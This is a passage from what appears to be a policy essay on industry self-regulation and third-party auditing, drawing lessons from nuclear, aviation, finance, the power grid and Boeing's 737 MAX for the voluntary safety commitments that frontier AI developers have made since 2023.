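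INPO rated the plant 5 again that autumn. When its team presented the results, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its interviews about the sleeping operators, but gave way after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts.

In a letter to the board dated 11 January 1988, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that the company had punished operators and plant managers but apparently nobody at head office, and he asked the board to send the letter to the company's insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. In his covering note to the NRC of 29 January, Austin maintained that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to a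 chronology kept by the campaign group TMIA. In April the company introduced a new chief executive to the NRC, whose *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that he confirmed the need for the shutdown order.

Three years of private warnings had failed to change the company's management. The change came after the NRC closed the plant and INPO bypassed the executives and went to the board. INPO deserves part of the credit, because it told the directors bluntly that reshuffling the same managers would not work. But the directors also faced financial pressure. TMIA reports a loss of $58 million from the shutdown, and filings before the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1987) opposed letting the company charge customers for the extra cost of replacement power.

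Pate also criticised the recovery plan for adding so many independent monitors, which he thought would weaken ordinary managers' responsibility. He suspected that the operators had behaved worse because they resented the General Electric engineers. He may have been right, but without the engineers the NRC might not have learned that operators were asleep.

### Whether INPO makes plants safer

Officials who deal with INPO speak highly of it. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that its process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Scott Morris, a former NRC official, said the regulator has in effect delegated some of its authority over training programmes to INPO. Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding.

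That record is some evidence of safety, but weaker than it may seem. Roughly 100 American reactors have run for over 40 years since then, or some 4,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a serious accident had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor each year, the industry would have had only about a 2 percent chance of avoiding one, so the risk was probably lower. But a clean record would have been quite likely at 1 in 5,000 (about 45 percent) and very likely at 1 in 50,000 (about 92 percent), even though the second risk is a tenth of the first.

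The most specific evidence is Khan's master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (1998). Khan built a computer model of how information flows between INPO and the industry and linked it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. According to Camacho, the simulation produced fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The model helps explain how learning from other plants could improve performance, but it is weak evidence that INPO did improve it, because a simulation's results depend on the relationships its builder puts in.

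It is hard to compare INPO's members with nonmembers because every American nuclear utility belongs to it, whereas some chemical firms stayed outside Responsible Care. INPO's influence is also hard to separate from the NRC's, since the NRC regulated the utilities throughout. At Peach Bottom, both bodies were complaining about the same managers in the same months.

Utilities have a financial motive to make the improvements INPO seeks. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO may help by showing managers how to avoid that cost, but the financial motive would have produced some of the improvement even without INPO.

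Peach Bottom is mixed evidence on whether INPO's ratings identify troubled plants. INPO put the plant in its lowest category almost 15 months before the NRC closed it, so the rating was informative. But INPO then raised the rating less than five months before the shutdown. If INPO published its old ratings, outsiders could judge it much better by checking whether plants with low ratings went on to have more trouble.

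### New reactor firms stay outside

INPO now has to persuade companies with a very different background. The US Department of Energy chose nine firms for a pilot programme of advanced reactors. The White House wanted the programme to produce sustained nuclear reactions by 4 July 2026. In April, Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

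Of the others, Oklo hoped to join INPO within the year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said joining was possible but made no commitment, and the remaining four gave no clear answer or none at all. Jimmy Glotfelty, an adviser to Aalo, said it was "too early" to commit fully before the firm knew how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors, and that INPO's model needed careful thought before anyone applied it to small reactors. Morris explained the hesitation differently, saying that newcomers are trying to make money, have not seen the efficiency gains that utilities credit to INPO, and are more likely to regard it as red tape.

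Place replied that the whole industry was at risk if the nuclear community did not come together. He conceded that INPO had developed around large conventional reactors, but said it had helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China and was inviting newcomers onto an advisory committee. Eleven suppliers were already in the programme, seven more had signed confidentiality agreements, and INPO was in early talks with another five. By his count, these were most of the leading companies in the field.

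Glotfelty's objection is reasonable for a firm that is still designing its plant. It gets weaker as the firm approaches operation, especially since many of these companies intend to run their own plants. Their absence from INPO also matters to the regulator. Nieh has justified plans to reduce NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and that argument doesn't apply to companies that have yet to build a plant or join INPO.

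### Candour and disclosure

INPO keeps its findings private so that people will speak freely. In 1987 it gave Philadelphia Electric a limited number of numbered copies of its exit notes and asked the company to return or destroy them within thirty days of the final report. It also preferred that members not share evaluation reports with outsiders.

Aviation offers another way to protect people who admit mistakes. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) describes aviation and nuclear power as industries where firms acting together have been key to improving safety. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash.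 United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, alert the authorities to hazards and put many of the accounts in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern a crime or an accident. It also generally waives the penalty for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days.

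People file these reports because being honest carries little risk for them and may protect them. But nobody can use the totals to measure safety, because if reports of near misses double, pilots may be making more mistakes or may just be admitting more of them.

Removing names works well when the hazard is a confusing chart or a badly worded instruction, because other pilots can learn from it without knowing who made the mistake. It works less well for a power station, because people living nearby want to know whether their plant is rated 5. Peach Bottom also shows that confidentiality can protect managers as well as candid employees. A scheme could keep interviews and field notes private but publish each plant's rating after a delay. Some managers would argue harder over ratings, and evaluators might soften their judgments, but the public would have some information about each plant.

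### Insurers

An insurer has more reason than most outsiders to want the truth, because it pays if something goes wrong. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members are nuclear utilities, required Philadelphia Electric, as a condition of cover, to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. Camacho notes that insurers still use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

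Reddy, in an essay on insurance and liability, adds that US law makes every reactor operator contribute after a major accident at any plant, so utilities share the cost as well as the blame.

The central difficulty in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) is that insurance also makes firms less careful by covering some of their losses. Insurers can counter this by charging risky firms more, leaving firms with part of the loss, inspecting them, and refusing to cover those that ignore a safety code. But insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or encourage clients to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than the firm's customers, particularly where one specialised insurer, preferably owned by its policyholders, covers a few large firms. He works for a company that underwrites AI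 risks, so he has an interest in favouring insurance, though his warnings about insurers' failures run against that interest.

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent losses above its policy limit. In the ten-firm example, an accident costs outsiders 10,000, and a precaution lowers its chance by one percentage point. Suppose the law makes the firm responsible for that loss, but the firm has few assets and buys cover for only 2,000. The precaution saves the insurer 20 in expected claims, so the insurer could reward the firm for taking it if it costs 10, but has no reason to press for it if it costs 50. If the cover were the full 10,000, the saving would be 100, and the insurer would want the precaution even at a cost of 50.

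### Hired auditors and the Gujarat trial

Many industries rely on third-party audits, and the audited firm usually hires and pays the auditor. The best evidence on how this affects audit results comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for some factories but not others.

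Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator measurements of air and water pollution. Auditors had to requalify every two years and could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. But plants paid on average about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. At that price, some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

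The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned about half of them at random to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to repeat 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
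- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. For particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, those auditors had reported 93 percent of plants within the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59 percent over it. Auditors had placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where only 19 percent belonged. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant in compliance.

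The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants where the central fund paid them than at plants that paid them directly. This makes it unlikely that the drop came merely from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those in the comparison group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group accounted for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

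The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report, so better audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

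Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the trial cannot show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped when auditors began receiving a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but all the auditors in that group got it at the same time. Two years is also too short to tell whether auditors and the engineers checking them would eventually collude. Duflo and colleagues estimated a net social gain of about $6,000 per plant but called the figure far from definitive.

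India's national rules now include part of this design. The Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025, require random assignment of auditors, ban them from auditing firms in which they have a financial interest, and let the government set fees. But the rules also include audits assigned by the project's owner in an auditor's duties, which could bring back the old arrangement. The critique *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could damage auditors' credibility.

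### Conditions for a trustworthy audit

The Gujarat trial measured pollution, which is much easier to check than the chance of a rare accident, so an audit of accident risk needs more than honest measurement. The following conditions also apply to the audits that frontier AI developers have promised.

1. Someone other than the firm chooses the auditor, and the firm cannot dismiss it for an unwelcome report.
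2. The fee covers the cost of doing the work and does not depend on the result. An audit that costs less than the tests it requires is a warning in itself.
3. Another body repeats a random sample of the checks without notice, and inaccurate auditors lose money or work. If it repeats one check in five, an auditor who falsifies ten has only about an 11 percent chance of escaping.
4. The audit covers the operations that could cause the disaster, and tests equipment and conduct as well as paperwork.
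5. Auditors can see original records and speak privately to staff on every shift, and the firm cannot punish anyone for talking to them.
6. The full report goes straight to the board and to an authority that can act on it. The public learns at least the overall result.

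## Punishing breaches and keeping the state behind the scheme

Checking a firm changes its behaviour only if a bad result has consequences. In Gujarat, honest audits did little to move plants just over the pollution limit, because the regulator rarely acted against them. In the ten-firm example, a firm that skips the precaution while the others keep to the agreement comes out 7 ahead. It has no reason to skip if

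chance of being caught × penalty ≥ 7.

If checkers catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to be at least 14. If they catch a tenth, it has to be at least 70, seven times the cost of the precaution. Members of a trade association are unlikely to vote for penalties that large, since any of them could be the next to pay.

A penalty of 70 is less harsh than it looks, because it only takes back what the firm can expect to have saved. If a firm skips the precaution every year and the checkers have a one in ten chance of noticing each time, it will on average have skipped for ten years when they catch it, and saved 70. A fine that recovered only the latest year's 7 would leave the firm 63 ahead.

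Raising a penalty also adds no deterrence once it exceeds what a firm has to lose. If closing down would cost the owners only 50, a fine of 70 has no more effect than a fine of 50, so the checkers must catch at least 14 percent of breaches to deter them.

### What a private body can take away

An association can publish the name of a member that breaks its code. Managers seem to dread this more than the financial risk would justify. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on interviews with executives whose companies had been through scandals. The executives cared deeply about the bad publicity, even though serious financial damage was not widespread. But the association has a reason to keep quiet, because its members share a reputation and naming one of them draws attention to the industry's failings.

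Insurers can do more harm to a careless firm than the press can if the firm needs insurance to operate, but a firm that can do without insurance can ignore them. American law requires reactor operators to carry insurance, so an insurer that demands to see inspection reports has power over a utility.

A member of a voluntary body can resign instead of paying a fine, so no association can collect more than membership is worth. If membership is worth 20 to a firm, expulsion costs it 20 and a larger fine only makes it leave. The scheme then has to catch at least 35 percent of breaches to deter the firm.

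Expulsion hurts a firm that cannot sell, insure itself or trade legally without membership. The chemical distributors' association could use it because suppliers wanted the assurance that membership gave them. The payment card industry wrote its own security standard for merchants, and a shop that can no longer take cards loses much of its trade. A chemical manufacturer expelled from Responsible Care would have lost far less, and it would have escaped whatever inspection the association carried out. Only the state can make a firm's whole business depend on membership, by making it illegal to trade without it.

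### The ladder of penalties

A state that stands behind a scheme still has to decide when to step in. Ayres and Braithwaite propose a ladder of penalties, which they draw as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end at the wide bottom. Their example, which might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, runs as follows:

1. Persuasion
2. A warning letter
3. A civil fine
4. Criminal prosecution
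5. Temporary closure or suspension of the firm's licence
6. Permanent loss of the licence

The regulator starts at the bottom of the enforcement ladder, moves up when the firm refuses to cooperate, and comes back down when it reforms. Game theorists call this strategy tit-for-tat. A player cooperates until the other cheats, retaliates, and then forgives once the cheating stops. The state can use a similar ladder for a whole industry. If self-regulation fails, it can move to enforced self-regulation, then to command regulation in which inspectors choose when to punish, and finally to command regulation in which punishment is automatic.

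The threat of a severe penalty as a last resort makes persuasion work as a first step, partly because a firm interested only in profit will listen to advice if it expects something worse to follow. Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price-control office during the Second World War, estimated that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would probably obey too, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. His figures were impressions, not measurements, but they plausibly describe an industry in which most firms will behave well if doing so does not make them look foolish.

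The reserve penalty also affects people who already want to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer, Smith, who thinks of a way to cheat. He then thinks of trouble with the tax office and, before calculating anything, remembers that he considers himself honest. If an auditor later treats an innocent mistake as fraud, Smith starts thinking about how to win instead of what he owes. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want punishment in the background, where it supports his conscience. Their account fits Short and Toffel's finding that American plants kept their promises better when they had made them without an explicit threat.

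A safety manager may be losing an argument with head office over money. Braithwaite saw such managers in coal mines and nursing homes take the inspector aside, point out the problem and show him the files, because the company would pay if an inspector insisted. Inspectors who came looking for someone to prosecute heard less. But managers would have had little reason to tip off an inspector who never punished anyone.

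A single drastic penalty cannot replace a ladder of penalties. Some regulators' only penalty is to withdraw a licence, but taking a television station off the air for a minor breach is politically impossible, and its owners know this. Suppose closure would cost a firm 1,000, and the regulator catches half of all breaches but closes the firm for only one in 500 of those it catches. The expected penalty for a breach is 1. If the regulator instead imposes a fine of 20 for every breach it catches, the expected penalty is 10, which is enough to deter a firm that gains 7 from a breach.

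### Objections to the ladder

Firms can exploit a regulator that always starts by negotiating. Langbein and Kerwin (1985) showed that a rational firm will often put off complying even when compliance would be worthwhile, because negotiation delays the expense and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that simple tit-for-tat has this fault, but argue that the regulator should escalate when a firm delays, with more frequent inspections as well as larger fines. This works if the regulator tracks how long negotiations have lasted.

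Persuasion is also useless against someone the regulator will never meet again, such as a traveller who cheats customs once. Ayres and Braithwaite concede this but argue that the state has the resources to go straight to punishment only for the most serious offences. Hazardous technology poses a similar problem, because if a regulator begins with friendly advice about a disabled safety system, a catastrophic accident may happen before it can follow up. It would be sensible to start with heavy sanctions for any breach that could directly kill many people, and to keep persuasion for lesser matters such as paperwork and training.

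Firms may capture regulators who are friendly with them. Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a third party, such as a union or a citizens' group, the standing to watch both the regulator and the firm. They also acknowledge that some proprietors are too angry at being told what to do to respond to incentives at all, so the most severe sanction has to be able to stop a firm from operating.

The evidence for the ladder is weaker than the argument for it. When Braithwaite and his colleagues sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, one group had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. It included the Reserve Bank, which could take over banks, and the regulators of offshore rigs, who could halt production. The theory predicts this pattern, but the study could not show whether these agencies achieved their aims, and an agency may also never punish because it is timid. Ayres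 and Braithwaite themselves warn that one lost case can destroy a reputation for invincibility. The chairman of Australia's broadcasting regulator probably weakened its reputation in 1987 by saying publicly that gaps in the law made it "a toothless tiger".

### FINRA, a private body with public backing

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, combines rules written by the industry with the state's severest sanctions. It began in 1939 as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) and took its present name in 2007 after merging with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) describes how FINRA works and recommends copying it for AI.

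Brokerage firms and their registered staff must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) before they can trade securities, so no firm can free-ride by staying outside. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, whose fees fund a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the budget of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. FINRA writes rules on how brokers treat customers, supervise employees and keep records. Major rule changes go out for public comment and need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them.

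FINRA examines its members, investigates complaints, and can impose fines, order restitution, and suspend brokers or bar them for life. Brokers can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Because FINRA keeps the fines it collects, critics see a conflict of interest. FINRA (2026) responds that it accounts for this money separately from its operating budget and restricts its use.

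Its worst scandal concerned prices. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, such as 20⅛ or 20⅜. A dealer profits from the gap between his buying and selling prices. If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the smallest gap is a quarter of a dollar. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and sells them again then pays $250 instead of the $125 that a gap of one eighth would cost.

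NASD owned Nasdaq and was also supposed to police it. In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules adequately, and that dealers had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), the resulting order contained 14 undertakings, including independent public representation in NASD's governance and an internal audit function that reported to a committee without an industry majority. Two academics using a database had found the problem among the dealers after NASD, which had the legal power to inspect every dealer, missed or ignored it.

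The second major failure involved Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage was a FINRA member. In December 2008 he confessed to a fraud that had run for decades, and FINRA afterwards set up a whistleblower office. Having a state agency oversee a private regulator gives a second chance to catch fraud, but the SEC missed this one too. Its own inspector general reported in 2009 that it had received detailed warnings about Madoff for years and had failed to act on them.

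The reforms of 1996 may now be partly undone. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), industry members held 10 of the board's 22 to 25 seats in 2026, the chief executive held one and public members held the rest. On 2 November FINRA asked the SEC to let industry members outnumber public ones by one or two on a smaller board. The audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the conflict behind the scandal ended when it sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff decide on enforcement. The sale did remove that conflict, but FINRA still has members who would like gentler rules, and the proposal would let them hold a majority on the committee that deals with regulatory policy.

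Some politicians want to abolish this arrangement, and a bill in Congress would move FINRA's rule-making, inspections and enforcement to the SEC. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes an executive who sells technology to financial firms and thinks brokers would welcome the change because the SEC has fewer rules. This suggests that a state agency is not always stricter than a self-regulator. The article also reports doubts that the SEC could handle the work, since hundreds of its employees left in 2025 and FINRA carries out thousands of examinations a year.

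The SEC sometimes takes back work it has left to the industry. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a large database that records orders and trades so that regulators can reconstruct what happened in a market. The exchanges and FINRA had to build and run it together. In November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take over the database, citing persistent problems with costs, funding and governance. The firms would still have to supply the data.

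### Whether a private body may punish

An arrangement like FINRA's raises a constitutional question in the United States because a private company is using something very like government power. American courts allow Congress to give such a body a role, provided a public agency supervises it, but how much supervision is enough is disputed.

In 2022 FINRA fined Alpine Securities $2.3 million and ordered its expulsion for allegedly charging customers unreasonable fees. Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it forces a firm to close at once, which a later victory cannot undo. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, would have halted the whole proceeding. He wrote,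 in a passage quoted in Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024), that "FINRA wields significant executive authority" of a kind that belongs to the president and his officers.

In 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's constitutional challenge to FINRA, relying heavily on the SEC's power to change any FINRA rule and review its disciplinary decisions, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine plans to appeal. A lawyer for other brokers calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the agency works from a record that FINRA compiled. FINRA has changed its rules so that it cannot expel any firm without an SEC review.

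Other brokers argue that fines of this sort require a jury. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represents the broker Eric Smith, reports that most of the judges on a federal panel acknowledged that the SEC had probably violated his right to a jury trial, but held that they could not act because he had not first complained to the SEC (NCLA, 2026). In July the same court declined a full rehearing of a challenge to FINRA's in-house discipline (Bantz, 2026, *6th Circ. Won't Rehear Mark Cuban-Backed FINRA Challenge*). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to take up the question (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

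Supervision can also be too slow to mean much. The New York Stock Exchange, another SRO, penalised Lek Securities in 2015, and NCLA complains that the SEC then took ten years to rule on the firm's appeal. Some of the most severe penalties, including lifetime bans, stay in force during such a wait. *DC Circ. Doubts SEC Delay Harmed Lek Securities* (Foretek, 2026) reported that judges seemed unmoved by the argument at a hearing in October 2026. But a person barred from an industry for ten years before any public official rules on the case has good reason to think that the private body really decides such cases.

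Judging from these cases, the private body can investigate, make recommendations and impose reversible penalties. A public agency should approve any decision that would close a firm, and it needs enough staff to decide quickly.

### How the grid's voluntary standards became law

The American and Canadian power companies began with a voluntary scheme. After a failure in Ontario cut off power to more than 30 million people in 1965, the industry set up what became the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote standards for running the shared grid. The companies had strong reasons to follow them, since one company's mistake can black out its neighbours. But some did not fully comply, and NERC had no legal power to make them, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation RAND.

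On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not trimmed enough. Its operators did not know that their control-room alarm software had failed. The outages spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario lost power. A joint American and Canadian task force found several violations of NERC's voluntary policies. Its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties for noncompliance.

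NERC had also been asking for mandatory standards. Congress authorized them in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first took effect in the United States in June 2007.

| | Voluntary scheme | Since June 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies that chose to | Every owner, operator and user of the bulk power system |
| Who writes the standards | The industry, through NERC | The industry, through NERC, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission |
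| Penalty | Pressure from other companies | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day under the 2005 Act, since raised for inflation |
| Who reviews penalties | Nobody | The commission, then the federal courts |

The commission can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it cannot write the standard itself, so the drafting stays with engineers who know the grid. Fines can be large. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout in Florida.

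Making industry-written standards legally enforceable did not fix their weaknesses, and the industry still had to agree to a standard before a company could be punished for breaking it. Mitch and colleagues cite a government review that found the grid's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover a leading standards organisation's best practices. The gap in cold-weather rules was worse. After a freeze knocked out power stations in Texas and the south-west in 2011, NERC published a voluntary guideline on preparing for winter. In a harder freeze in February 2021, more than 4.5 million Texan homes and businesses lost power and the state counted 246 deaths. NERC wrote binding winter rules only around the time of that disaster.

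### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long relied on people in the industry to help certify aircraft. Since 2009 it has let Boeing run a unit of its own employees who can determine on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing pays them and the FAA supervises the unit. These employees exercise the state's authority inside the company whose product they judge, rather than enforcing an industry code.

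The 737 MAX, an update of an older jet, had larger engines that changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on one sensor, although the aircraft carried two, and could activate repeatedly if that sensor was wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered the software, and the pilots could not recover.

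Three official inquiries examined how the aircraft had passed, and they broadly agreed. A panel of American and foreign regulators reported in October 2019, the Democratic majority staff of the House transportation committee in September 2020, and the Transportation Department's inspector general in 2020 and 2021.

During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training said they did not. The regulators' panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

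In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. The House committee found that several Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this test and that none of them told the agency.

They also worked under pressure. In a 2016 survey that Boeing ran itself, 39 percent of the designated employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The commercial stakes were large. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave the company a strong reason to describe MCAS as a minor addition. In 2021 it admitted, in a settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. (A jury later acquitted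 the only one whom prosecutors charged.)

Understaffing made it hard for the FAA to notice any of this. Around 45 people in its Boeing office oversaw a unit of roughly 1,500. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. More engineers would have helped only if managers had stopped siding with Boeing.

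The FAA had another chance to intervene after the first crash, when its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than many other countries, and kept it on the ground for 20 months.

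The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, many times the $244 million criminal penalty in its settlement, so the company had a strong financial reason to be careful. This incentive did not prevent the crashes, because the people making each decision underestimated the danger or did not pass on what they knew. A penalty cannot deter managers from taking a risk they have persuaded themselves does not exist, and the FAA's designated employees were there to correct that kind of mistake.

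In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and prohibited managers from interfering with them. Manufacturers must now disclose critical safety information, and the FAA must check the assumptions behind a critical new system before delegating approval of that system. An expert panel required by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect designated employees' pay and furlough ranking.

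In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX in flight because Boeing's workers had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factories. In 2019 it had already taken back from Boeing the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue these certificates again in alternate weeks, so that FAA inspectors could compare Boeing's certification with their own. This is a sensible way to return a delegated power, since the agency can take it back without a new law.

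### What working public backing has in common

Mitch and colleagues studied what makes American firms comply with security rules. They compared seven regimes (one of their tables lists eight), including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the grid, hospitals, defence contractors and payment cards. They could see how each regime operated and where firms failed to comply, but they could not establish which regime gave the best security, because few of the firms' results are public.

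Each regime needed clear requirements, an organisation with the authority and staff to run it, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied. The body overseeing the grid lacked authority before 2005. The programme that approves cloud computing services for federal use had the authority but could not process applications fast enough, so some agencies used unapproved services. The health department's privacy office at one point had 60 investigators for more than a million doctors, insurers and other organisations. The FAA had similar trouble overseeing Boeing, although it had only one company to watch.

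Trusting firms to report on themselves worked badly. For some years the Defense Department let contractors declare that they met its cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and the department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. The health department found similar problems when it started auditing. Outside checks also failed when the tools were poor. Some scanners that test merchants' systems for the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, and the merchants still got their certificates.

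Regulators in these regimes usually reserved severe punishment for serious, repeated or wilful breaches. A firm that failed a check normally got a plan with deadlines for fixing the problem, and fines or the loss of a licence came later, if at all. This is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, though the study does not show that the mild approach caused the compliance. Withdrawing a privilege worked only on firms that valued it. A nuclear operator cannot run without its licence, but a company that finds the rules for handling secret documents too burdensome can stop bidding for secret work.

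Government backing can also lapse. For years, a US programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against theft and sabotage. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so the federal agency in charge could no longer enforce it, and the programme no longer obliged plants to keep up their fences and cameras.

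## Judging the safety promises frontier AI developers have made since 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the commitments. Staff and outsiders would try to make new models misbehave before release, a practice called red-teaming. The companies would share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect unreleased model weights, the files that constitute a model, because anyone who copies them has the model. They would also reward people who reported flaws, help the public recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models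 could and could not do. The last two promises, to research harms to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change, were vaguer.

The commitments were to last until binding rules covered the same issues. At first they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company that trailed the leaders could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

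In May 2024, 16 companies, including xAI, France's Mistral, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The leading American developers promised at the summit to maintain and follow safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Google and xAI have their own.

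### One clause and what xAI did with it

In a framework, a developer typically promises that if a model can do X, it will apply safeguard Y and hold the model back until it has. This form lets people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous agree on what to do if it does. A company also pays nothing when it signs, because the expense comes only once a model can do X.

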